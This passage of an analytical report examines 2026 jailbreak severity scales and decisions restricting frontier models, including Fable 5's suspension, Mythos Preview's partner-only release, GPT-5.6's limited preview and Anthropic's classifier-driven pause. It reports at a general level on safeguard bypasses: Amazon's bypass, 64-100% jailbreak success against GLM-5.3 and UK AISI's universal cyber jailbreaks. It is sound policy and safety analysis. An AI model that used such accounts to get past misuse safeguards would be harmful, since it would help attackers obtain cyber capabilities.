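Amazon's bypass would also be level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, even though the technique was simple. Most of the June dispute would then be about the score for capability gain.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

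### What a developer-led scale may miss

The rule against lowering a level is less strict than it looks, because the developer can also decide the scores that determine the level. Capability gain depends on which other tools the assessor tries and how hard they work to get the same result with them. In June, Anthropic ran that comparison itself while its newest models were offline, which gave it a strong interest in the outcome. An outside body such as CAISI could repeat the comparison if the developer shared the technique.

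A jailbreak can also score low while the danger is growing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, though CAISI published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Once such a model is available, a jailbreak that gets similar help from Fable 5 should score lower. The lower score is correct for that jailbreak, but it falls because attackers now have more help from elsewhere.

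The four axes also leave out how long a jailbreak worked and how many people used it. Two techniques with identical scores get the same initial level, even if the developer blocked one within an afternoon and left the other working for three months. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, although a well-funded group might be close to finding it independently.

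The scale also does not measure how much a repair disrupts legitimate users' work. The repair of Fable 5 raised the question of whether a low-severity jailbreak justifies a classifier that interrupts thousands of programmers. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help with a dispute about biology. It also leaves out who has access to a model, which seems to have worried US officials at least as much as the bypass did.

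In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, similar to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but companies would still have a conflict of interest when rating failures of their own products.

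### Four decisions compared

Three other decisions in 2026 limited who could use a leading model. The table sets them beside the Fable 5 case:

| Decision | Who decided | Evidence made public | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Claude Mythos Preview goes only to selected partners | Anthropic, in coordination with US security agencies | Tests of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws | No date; two months later Anthropic released a similarly capable model with safeguards |
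| 12 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline | The US government, though Anthropic extended the suspension to all users | Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of Amazon's report | Government approval |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI's account of its capability and safeguard tests | More testing and talks with the government |
| 30 November: Anthropic announces a pause on general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Amodei's statement that the filters fell short | Misuse classifiers that meet Anthropic's standard |

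### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, rather than in response to a safeguard failure. The model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more software companies, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

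Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. They also consider GLM-5.3 one of the comparable models that defenders had been preparing for, which puts the head start at about five months. That was not long enough; Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it, so the number found overstates what the restriction achieved.

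Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. In October it admitted more people to a programme that gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

### GPT-5.6

In June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict who could use GPT-5.6 at first. A source told Axios that the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

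OpenAI agreed, but objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argues that the flagship version, Sol, was below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

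Accounts differ on who controlled the release. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

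OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had more reason to comply than it would have had a month earlier, because the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market. One person familiar with the Fable 5 directive had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public after a shorter delay than Fable 5 and without an export-control order, even though its known jailbreaks were more serious. UK AISI's experts, who had inside information, repeatedly found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 unlocked little that was not available elsewhere. OpenAI did work to block the jailbreaks found by UK AISI before launch, and it had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic.

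On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes as rivalling Mythos. The update drew much less political opposition than Fable 5, which adds to the doubt. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was open to everyone.

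The government's test results might have explained the difference, but the Center for AI Safety says officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on what the companies say about their own models.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six weeks in the headline refer to a separate delay in training the company's next model. Amodei gave no date for the end of the release pause.

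This is the only one of the four decisions that a developer attributed directly to the quality of its own filters. In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice on biology, launching Fable 5 with a crude filter instead of waiting for a better one.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the delays as very costly.

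Outsiders cannot tell from Amodei's statement how far the classifiers fell short, or what result would be good enough to resume releases. Anthropic could publish a target, such as how much expert red-teaming a classifier must withstand and what share of harmless requests it may block. Otherwise, commercial pressure could lead the company to relax its standard without anyone outside noticing. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, who now work inside Anthropic, would be well placed to check.
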